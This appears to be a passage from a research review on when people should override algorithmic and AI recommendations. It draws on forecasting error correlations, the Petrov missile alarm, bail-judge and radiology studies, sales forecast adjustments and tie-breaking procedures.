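On new kinds of question, there may be no outcomes to learn from yet. The method that Byun and Wilder propose for this situation, described earlier, is safe only if the person's errors and the AI's don't move together too strongly. Write H for the person's forecast, A for the AI's, and θ (theta) for the truth. If the person's forecast is already calibrated, putting some weight on the AI's forecast is certain to reduce the average squared error if, and only if,

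largest possible Cov(H, A | θ) < smallest possible Cov(A, θ) × Var(H | θ) ÷ Var(H)

The left side is the covariance of their errors, and the last fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts due to noise.

Since the person can measure the covariance of the two forecasts without any outcomes, the condition reduces to something simpler in Byun and Wilder's model:

Cov(H, A) < smallest possible Cov(A, θ)

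The AI's forecasts must be known to follow the truth more closely than they follow the person's forecasts. Squared error is then guaranteed to fall by the square of the difference between the two sides, divided by the variance of A.

For example, suppose the truth and the AI's forecasts both have a variance of 1, and the person's average squared error is 0.50. The person knows only that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4.

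| Covariance of the AI's forecasts with the person's | Correlation of their errors if the AI is as poor as it could be | Squared error the person can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.50 (no improvement) |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, but it is much more useful to someone whose forecasts differ from its own. This counts against choosing an AI because it usually agrees with you.

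The difficulty is that someone who doesn't know how good the AI is can't tell whether to move toward its forecast or away from it. If they knew the AI's exact covariance with the truth, they could benefit whenever it differed from the AI's covariance with their own forecasts. If the covariance with the truth were lower, they would move slightly away from the AI's forecast, because that forecast would mostly repeat their own errors.

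#### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963. It was 0.216 when people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science experiments.

The first figure probably overstates how much people and GPT-5 have in common. If an error is the forecast minus what happened, two forecasters who say about 50% to every yes-or-no question will have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The condition above avoids this by comparing forecasts only among events with the same outcome. The forecasts were also surprisingly bad, with an average squared error of 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, while answering 50%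 every time would give 0.25. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216. Something may be odd about this selection of questions or how the researchers matched them with outcomes. The correlation of 0.216 for the social science experiments is more believable.

Byun and Wilder ran 12 tests of instructions intended to make the errors less alike, and only one turned a positive correlation negative. In that test, the same instruction to contradict typical forecasters lowered the correlation on the social science experiments from 0.216 to −0.338. GPT-5-mini's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining its forecasts with people's gave an error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary instructions and 0.00524 for people's recalibrated forecasts alone. The gain was small because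 people were much more accurate than the model on these experiments.

#### Does a formula learned on one topic work on another?

A person with no outcomes for a new topic might reuse a formula from an older one. Byun and Wilder tested this by leaving out one topic at a time. They used the other topics to find the best weights for the human and AI forecasts, then applied them to the omitted topic. For comparison, they also fitted weights to half of the omitted topic's own data.

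| Topic | Squared error with borrowed weights | Squared error with the topic's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| *ForecastBench* | | |
| Prices | 0.178 | 0.343 |
| Violent events | 0.121 | 0.111 |
| *Social science experiments* | | |
| Agenda setting | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| Immigration attitudes | 0.0029 | 0.0005 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 0.0205 | 0.0133 |

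Weights from other topics worked as well as the topic's own weights for agenda setting, and better for questions about prices, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data. For immigration and for race, they produced more than six times the error. Some of that extra error may come from changes in how accurate people were, since the formula also weighted the human forecasts.

Byun and Wilder looked for a way to identify risky topics beforehand, without knowing outcomes, by checking for changes in how the human and AI forecasts move together. It didn't work consistently. Among the social science topics, this relationship changed most for experiments on political representation, yet borrowed weights did slightly better there than the topic's own. A good record of combining human and AI judgment on one subject is therefore limited evidence of how well it will work on another, even within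 a single field.

### Petrov and the missile alarm

The best-known example of a person overruling a confident machine on an unfamiliar case dates from 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that processed early-warning satellite data when a computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov recalls in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but he reported it as a false alarm.

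Accounts differ on what Petrov kept from his superiors. The BBC says he breached his instructions by not passing on the launch warnings. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the first alarm probably went up the whole chain of command automatically, and that Petrov's assessment followed it.

He had several reasons for doubt:

- He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In the words of Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, he decided that "nobody starts a war with just five missiles".
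- The satellite system had entered service only in December 1982, and its reliability was still in question.
- The operators could also look at the satellite's pictures, which did not confirm a launch.
- Radar operators told him that they had seen no missiles. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so even real missiles would have been out of the radars' sight for a while.

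Forden and colleagues guess that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors and looked like the hot exhaust of missiles. The sun, the base and the satellite could line up this way near the autumn equinox, and this was the first autumn equinox since the system had entered service. Their reconstruction fits the finding of a Soviet commission, which, according to Podvig, reportedly blamed the software for misreading the signal in difficult lighting. The computer was not necessarily a trained model, but it had the same weakness as in the pump example, because it gave its highest rating to a signal its designers had not anticipated.

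Petrov was far less confident than the computer, so the confidence-gap rule would have favoured the computer. He told the BBC thirty years later that he had never been absolutely sure, and put the odds at 50-50.

A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a nuclear war would begin that night, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the new system would raise a false alarm. Even if the system detected every real attack, ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Suppose also that false alarms usually showed only a few missiles, but just one real attack in 20 would begin that way. If an alarm showed only a few missiles, the odds against a real attack would then be about 200 to 1.

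However, one famous success doesn't establish a rule for overrides, and the stakes in this case may have been lower than in the usual story. Podvig judges that the alarm would probably have been recognised as false anyway, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. At most, it could have led to a preliminary command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch.

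Podvig describes another incident that casts some doubt on Petrov's belief that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake.

These incidents also can't show how well such officers would have recognised a real attack, because none came. Even an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have been right every time.

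## Do overrides improve decisions in practice?

Petrov's override is famous partly because it was right. A fair record also has to include forgotten overrides and what would have happened if people had followed the machine. Researchers have assembled such records for courts and companies. On average, overrides clearly did harm in some settings and helped a little in others. In nearly every setting, a minority of people or a particular kind of override did much better than the average.

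### Bail judges

The most thorough study concerns bail, the decision whether to release an arrested person before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

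An algorithm gives each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, by adding up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime, and release for everyone else.

The judge sees the scores and recommendation in a report that also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant has a phone number, and any concerns a court officer has added. Judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

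#### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Comparing judges by the misconduct among the people they released would be unfair, because a strict judge who releases only the safest 70% of defendants should see less misconduct than a lenient one who releases 95%, even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. A judge may also override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, which is a difference in values rather than a mistake about risk.

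Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they ask what the misconduct rate among released defendants would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release would choose the same 80%, so the two misconduct rates would match. Any gap between the rates comes from releasing different people.

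Judges detained some of the people in that lowest-scoring 80%, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have committed misconduct or that none would.

The researchers solved this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so different judges saw similar defendants on average. In a made-up example, one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and sees a misconduct rate of 12% among those released, a second releases 90% and sees 13%, and a third releases 95% and sees 13.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing, so 14% is the estimated rate for all low-scoring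 defendants, including those in jail.

Angelova and colleagues drew such a line for each of several risk-score cutoffs. They estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants. The lines required little extrapolation at the lower cutoffs, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

#### What they found

At the same release rates, defendants' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

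They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than chance. Releasing defendants at random would produce an expected misconduct rate of 14.7%, however many were released, because a random selection has the same average risk as the whole group. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. If both figures are right, the defendants whom judges detained were safer on average than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, so the other 17% would have had a misconduct rate of about 9% if released.

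This comparison with chance is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anything from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the detained defendants could be as risky as the released ones, or somewhat riskier. Even if the finding is right, releasing everyone would increase the amount of misconduct, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to about 15. The rate among released defendants would fall because 17 more people would be free, most of whom would cause no trouble.

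The 90% figure was less sensitive to the researchers' assumptions. In one version of the analysis, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, which suggests that judges didn't look bad just because they cared more about preventing violent crime than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges weren't trading accuracy for racial fairness either, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk.

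#### Why some judges did better

Angelova and colleagues couldn't measure each judge precisely, so they sorted the judges into two groups. The weaker group contains every judge with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contains the rest. Some judges in the stronger group probably did no better than the algorithm. Overall, though, the stronger group's defendant misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's at the same release rates, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

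The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same risk scores, and they gave similar weight to its inputs, such as whether a defendant was on parole. The researchers then trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from those inputs alone. Each model follows its group's usual pattern and always makes the same decision for defendants with the same inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm.

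The judges in the stronger group did better than the model of their habits, and those in the weaker group did worse. Habits accounted for only 0.7 of the weaker group's 3.5 points. The rest came from factors outside the algorithm's inputs that led a judge to treat two defendants differently. In the stronger group, these factors seem to have been private information that helped predict misconduct, but in the weaker group they were mostly noise.

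That comparison alone doesn't rule out luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by their results, and a judge can get good results for a few years by chance. But the differences between judges persisted, which luck wouldn't explain. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with performance in the second half, after adjusting for statistical noise.

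The reports suggest that the weaker judges gave some facts the wrong weight. They were less willing than the stronger judges to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although these facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult and people about whom the court officer had noted a serious concern, although both facts predicted misconduct.

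Weaker judges also seem to have overreacted to recent events. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Such a case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. Over the next four shifts, the weaker group's release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the stronger group's hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of defendants the algorithm rated as low-risk, and the misconduct rate did not detectably fall. The contrast between the two groups is only suggestive, because each group's figure has a standard error of 2.2 points.

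In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges put less weight on demographics such as race and more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. Compared with weaker judges, stronger judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to require money for release, 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

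This last difference complicates the explanation, because a judge who sends someone to drug treatment may be preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. If so, part of the stronger group's advantage comes from helping the people they release, which an algorithm that only recommends release or detention can't do.

A court would struggle to pick out its stronger judges without a record of their results. Experience, political party, gender and having a law degree did not distinguish them from the others. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one could easily have stood out by chance.

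Pressure to follow the algorithm didn't help much either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed in the meantime. The judges followed the algorithm more often only in the direction that looks safe to voters, rather than using its ranking of who is risky.

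### Sales forecasts

Companies that supply shops have to forecast sales of each product. Software usually makes a first forecast from past sales, and employees then adjust it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a food manufacturer, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Employees at the food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts.

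Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, report that people's adjustments to software forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies, where the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. These forecasters probably did better than the judges partly because they often knew something important that the software could not take into account, such as a promotion planned for the following month.

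The average hides large differences between kinds of adjustment:

| Kind of adjustment | Effect on accuracy in the three companies |
|---|---|
| Large | Usually helped |
| Small | Made little difference, and often did harm |
| Downward | Helped much more often |
| Upward | Helped less often, and more than a third went in the wrong direction |

Fildes and Goodwin think that large adjustments do well because making them takes courage. An employee who doubles a forecast will have to answer for it if sales stay flat, so most people do it only when they have solid information. Small changes carry no such risk, and people made them for weaker reasons. Some seemed to want to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, then got tired and accepted the later ones. Others had found explanations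 for random movements in the sales graph, much as Meehl's experts saw "broken leg" exceptions where there were none.

They attributed the trouble with upward adjustments to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because the usual way of measuring percentage error favours low forecasts. Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. A forecast of 100 is wrong by 100% of sales in the first case and 33% in the second, an average of 67%. A forecast of 50 is wrong by 0% and 67%, an average of 33%. The low forecast looks twice as good, although it would leave the company short of stock half the time. But the choice of measure can't explain adjustments that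 went in the wrong direction, which were more common when people adjusted upwards.

The software was also weaker than it needed to be. One company never gave it sales data more than three years old, and employees sometimes limited it to the last six months. Some of what people added may therefore have been information they had withheld from the software.

#### An override that was aiming at something else

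At the fourth company, the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the employees were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, which is a higher number, rather than predicting sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, an employee might raise this to 550 because demand would rarely exceed 550.

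An employee who does this is guarding against the worse of two errors, like the doctor who treats a patient with only a 25% chance of being ill. A study that scores the result as a forecast will count this sensible decision as a mistake. The same could happen in any study of overrides that measures one goal when people are pursuing another. This is less of a concern for the bail judges, because the law gives them a single goal and Angelova and colleagues tried several versions of it.

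The retailer's employees weren't necessarily making good decisions, though. They had never decided how often they could accept running out of a product, or checked whether their adjustments left the shops with too much stock. They also called the adjusted figures "forecasts", so a colleague could easily mistake 550 for expected sales.

#### Dividing the work

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, ran a more recent experiment at a car parts retailer to measure how profits change when buyers can override a data-driven tool. They thought overrides might help because managers may have private information that the tool lacks.

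George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) draws on this experiment to suggest splitting the decision in two. The buyers would choose which products to stock, because they hear things about the market that aren't in the data and so are likely to know more than the algorithm. The algorithm would then decide how much of each product goes to each shop, sparing the buyers thousands of small decisions of the kind that went badly for the forecasters.

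### Hiring, child welfare and medical guidelines

The result in hiring is closer to the bail study's. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found, as Angelova and colleagues summarise it, that managers who often overruled an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. If managers mostly overruled it because they had noticed something important about an applicant, those who did so more often should have ended up with hires that were at least as good. This comparison between managers is weaker evidence than the comparison at equal release rates, because managers who often overrule the algorithm may differ in other ways, such as having fewer good applicants to choose from.

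One of the more encouraging cases comes from a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where an algorithm gives each report a risk score and a worker decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were more likely to override recommendations based on wrong scores than those based on correct ones, according to an earlier version of the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022).

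The fault created a useful test because nobody planned it and the screen showed workers only a number. Suppose two families both have a score of 18 on the screen, but one should have had a 6. Workers who relied only on the score would override the recommendation equally often for both. If they override it more often for the family that should have had a 6, they must be using something else, such as what the caller said or the family's records.

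So the workers had their own information and used it in the right direction. This doesn't show that their overrides did more good than harm. A large error in a score is easier to notice than a small one, and most recommendations came from scores the system had calculated correctly. As Angelova and colleagues point out, neither this study nor the one on hiring measured how much human discretion changed the accuracy of decisions.

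Doctors face a similar choice when a guideline recommends one treatment and they prefer another. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of this. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) looked at patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that differences in how much patients stood to benefit didn't justify most departures from the guidelines. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense. A guideline is much cruder than a risk score, but the two studies again suggest that the value of an exception depends heavily on who makes it.

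### Radiologists with and without the AI

Records from courts and companies show what people decided after seeing a recommendation, but not what they would have decided without it. Agarwal and colleagues observed both by running an experiment. Radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients under four conditions: with no other information, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings.

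The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, lab results and measurements such as blood pressure. It brought the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the correct answers.

The size of that benefit is somewhat uncertain. Most of the conditions in the study have no definitive test, so the "correct" answer was the average opinion of five specialists, who had also read the clinical history. Radiologists who saw the history may have agreed with the specialists more often partly because they had read the same notes. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they defined the correct answer in several other ways, but every definition relied on radiologists' opinions.

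#### Helpful in some cases, harmful in others

Radiologists didn't ignore the AI. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%.

Radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average with the AI, because gains and losses cancelled out. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it was unsure. They also improved in cases where, without the AI, they had been unsure, and got worse where they had been confident that the condition was absent.

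Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to the two errors described in the first section, underweighting the AI and treating its evidence as independent. To measure the underweighting, they fitted a formula to the radiologists' odds before and after seeing the AI's output. In the best-fitting version, if the AI's evidence had been independent, evidence that should have multiplied a radiologist's odds by 9 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

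Underweighting alone would only have wasted some of the benefit, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up better informed than before. The second error can do harm because it can move people in the wrong direction.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. The radiologist has already noticed a hazy patch and put the chance at 50%. The AI usually gives 60% for patches like this, so its 30% means that something about this one looks harmless, and she should lower her estimate. If she instead treats the AI's answer as evidence separate from the patch, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is well above the 10% base rate.

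The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen to someone who made this mistake. The radiologists' average error was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how much the AI changed it.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent evidence | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and no further than it should | 25% | −0.095 |
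| Moves the right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The AI greatly improved a quarter of the readings and slightly worsened the rest.

The lost benefit is considerable. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often each party would assign a higher probability of a condition to a patient who has it than to one who doesn't. The AI did this 85% of the time. A formula that correctly weighted the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading would have done so 88% of the time.

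As with the judges, results differed from person to person. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's help. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. But those with a more realistic view of their own accuracy tended to gain more, according to a 2026 reanalysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

#### Working next to the AI

Because the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would be better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. The AI would decide alone when it is confident that a condition is absent, since in those cases it did better than radiologists who had seen its prediction. A radiologist would decide most of the uncertain cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction.

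How many cases should involve a radiologist depends on the cost of missing a disease. For cloudy areas in the lungs, a common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100, while a radiologist should be involved in about half if the cost is very high. Seeing the AI's predictions also made radiologists about 4% slower.

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would let them see the AI's prediction for many more patients. The case for keeping radiologists and the AI separate therefore depends on errors that training might reduce. The radiologists in the experiment had read about how the AI worked and looked at 50 examples of its predictions, but they never found out whether their answers in the study were right.

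### Do these results apply to current AI?

None of these studies involved a language model. The bail algorithm is a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand, and the forecasting software extrapolated from past sales. The radiology AI was a 2019 image classifier that couldn't read the patient's notes. Agarwal and colleagues say that their advice to work next to the AI, instead of with it, may not hold for generative AI.

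The evidence on successful overrides may become outdated sooner than the rest. In each case, people did well because the tool lacked a fact that was often already written down. The bail algorithm didn't use the court officer's concerns, even though they were in the same report as its score. The forecasting software had no information about a promotion the company had planned. A current system could read both if someone gave it access. Angelova and colleagues similarly recommend building the facts that the best judges rely on into the bail algorithm.

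Even a modest improvement in the algorithm makes it harder for people to improve on its decisions. Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison with a more sophisticated machine-learning model that used the same inputs as the table of points. It lowered the misconduct rate by another 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

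The mistakes that made overrides harmful depend less on the quality of the tool. Even with a better model, a judge could still be influenced by last week's murder case, and a sales team by its hopes for a good month. Double counting might even become more common, since a model that uses the clinical notes as well as the X-ray relies on more of the same evidence as the radiologist.

Unlike a risk score, a language model can also answer questions. A judge who could ask why a defendant's score is so high might discover that the algorithm had counted an old conviction twice, and override it for a good reason. But a fluent explanation might also persuade her to abandon a correct override. The older studies can't show which would happen more often, because their tools gave people only a number that they couldn't question.

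## How should a person decide whether to override?

People often settle a disagreement with an algorithm by splitting the difference. If the software predicts sales of 200 and a manager predicts 180, she writes down 190. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit "naïve advice-weighting". In their model, people combine the two forecasts like this:

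final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

The weight *w* stays the same in every case, whether or not the person knows something the algorithm doesn't.

### When the best answer lies outside both forecasts

Suppose a manager runs an ice-cream kiosk in a park, and her software forecasts sales from the season, the weekday and the weather. She is worse than the software at judging those things, and this weekend she underestimates their effect by 70 sales. But she knows that there will be a concert in the park on Saturday, which will add 50 sales. (The numbers are made up.)

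| | Software | Manager's own forecast | Halfway between | Software plus the concert | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, no concert | 200 | 130 | 165 | 200 | 200 |
| Saturday, concert | 200 | 180 | 190 | 250 | 250 |

On Saturday, the manager has a good reason to expect more sales than the software predicts, yet averaging her estimate with the software's lowers the forecast. Changing the weights would not help, because any average of 180 and 200 lies between them and the right answer is 250. On Friday, she has no extra information, so averaging only adds her misjudgement of the weather to the forecast.

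Algebra shows why the average is wrong on both days. Let P be the sales that the software's data imply, V the effect of the manager's private information, and *e* her error in judging the software's data. The software forecasts P, and she forecasts P + V + *e*. An average that gives her forecast weight *w* is P + *w*V + *we*, so it includes only a fraction *w* of the effect of her private information and the same fraction of her error. As Balakrishnan and colleagues put it, people stick too closely to the algorithm when their private information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't.

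Averaging the software's and the manager's forecasts can still beat either one alone. Suppose the software misses V, the effect on sales of what only the manager knows, while the manager's forecast includes V but also her own error, *e*. If V and *e* vary independently from day to day around zero, with typical sizes of 30 and 40 sales, the software is typically off by 30 and the manager by 40, but an average with the best fixed weight (36% on the manager) is typically off by only 24. Averaging is reasonable if the manager can't separate what she knows from what she has misjudged. If she can, she should start from the software's forecast and add only V.

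Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, people predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They did tend to give the algorithm a fixed weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61%. In the second, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. In the third, steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm cut the error by 34%. Many organisations could start listing an algorithm's inputs at once, because this is much easier than explaining how a complicated model works.

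People can make the same mistake with probabilities. Suppose an AI puts a patient's chance of illness at 80%. A doctor who reads the scan less well puts it at 60%, but she has also found a sign that is twice as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, whatever the scan shows. The sign doubles the AI's odds of illness from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the probability to 89%. Averaging the two estimates would wrongly lower it to 70%.

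### Asking for an adjustment

An organisation can also let the algorithm make the final forecast and use the person's judgment as one of its inputs. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information they have but it doesn't use. They prove that, when people make random errors, this leads to more accurate predictions than the usual approach of asking them what sales will be.

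The question matters only if the kiosk manager's errors are random. If she always guessed 70 too low, the algorithm could learn to add 70 to her forecasts. It can't do that if she is 70 too low one day and 40 too high the next. Asking her only for the adjustment avoids those errors because she no longer has to judge the season and the weather.

The table continues the kiosk example, with private information that is typically worth 30 sales. The software alone would be off by 30 sales. The table assumes the algorithm gives the manager's answer the best possible weight.

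| Her random error about the software's data | Her random error about her private information | Typical error if she gives a forecast | Typical error if she gives an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 26 | 21 |
| 40 | 60 | 28 | 27 |
| 0 | 30 | 21 | 21 |

The adjustment helps most when people are erratic about data the algorithm already has, and least when they are erratic about their own information. Ibrahim and colleagues proved both patterns, and their experiments with students and online workers supported them.

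The wording of the question can't give people information they lack. Small adjustments often did harm in the companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, so anyone who uses this method should make it easy to answer that no adjustment is needed.

### A missing input may not be new information

A further difficulty is that a fact the model lacks can be a strong predictor and still add little to the model's accuracy. In the house-price experiment by Holstein and colleagues, the model lacked three facts that participants could see: a rating of the house's materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Each strongly predicted price on its own. Giving the model the rating raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and adding the bathrooms raised it by another 4.6. The heating added only 0.8 points, because the facts the model already had contained most of the same information.

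A person who raised the price by the full value of good heating would therefore count much of that value twice. Information overlap can be large even for a fact the model never receives. The person needs to ask what heating a house like this usually has, and adjust the price only if this one differs. One participant did roughly this, assuming the model had taken "an average stance" on the missing facts and moving the price up or down from there.

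A model's predictions can still help when it lacks some information, just as the weather still matters to the kiosk manager when there is a concert. Another participant noticed that the model lacked information and wrongly concluded that its predictions were no help at all.

Reminders of the missing facts may have failed to improve accuracy because people had little room to improve. Everyone saw the true prices of 12 practice houses, the screen showed only eight facts, and even the people with no reminders learned to use the ratings and bathrooms. Someone reading a hospital record with hundreds of entries might benefit more from reminders.

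### Asking a second person

Another way to avoid bad averaging is to stop asking people to weigh the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers compared the tie-break procedure with ordinary AI advice by recombining about 41,000 judgments from ten earlier datasets, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

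The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, which were about a third of the total:

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tie-breaker is right | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. This made them 33 points more accurate than the tie-breakers when the AI was wrong, but 37 points less accurate when it was right. At these rates, using tie-breakers improves accuracy when the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In these datasets, it was right in about 62%.

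The gain is better credited to having someone with no first answer to defend settle the disagreement than simply to collecting human judgments first. In at least two of the datasets, the people who received advice had also answered before seeing it.

The procedure is a majority vote among two people and an AI, so it rejects the AI's answer only when both people oppose it. If all three err independently, the odds that two people who agree are right equal the square of one person's odds. With people who are right 70% of the time, the vote beats the AI alone as long as the AI is right less than 84% of the time. That threshold falls to 52% with people who are right 51% of the time, as they were at spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right about 87% of those reviews, while the vote would be right about 69% of the time, so following the AI would have been better. In practice, a person brought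 in to break a tie also tends to share the AI's mistakes, which makes the vote less useful than it would be if their errors were independent.

The second person's time is needed in 22 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this tie-breaking role. When the tie-breaker was a high performer, weak performers gained 17 points compared with AI advice and strong performers gained 5.6.

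Having a second person break the tie can also discard information that only the first person has. In a hospital, the first doctor may have examined the patient while the second has only the scan. If the second doctor sides with the AI, the first is outvoted even though neither the second doctor nor the AI has considered what the examination found. The first doctor should share that finding, but not the diagnosis, so that the second can weigh the finding independently.

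### Who should be allowed to override?

An organisation can forbid overrides, allow them only for stated reasons, allow them only from people with a good record, or leave everyone free to decide. Suppose the staff of a benefits office want to override an AI's yes-or-no decision in 100 cases, and both kinds of error are equally bad. In 20 cases they can point to a documented fact that the AI didn't use, and they are right in 16 of these. In the other 80 they have only an impression, and they are right in 32. Staff with a good record propose 20 of the 100 overrides and are right in 12.

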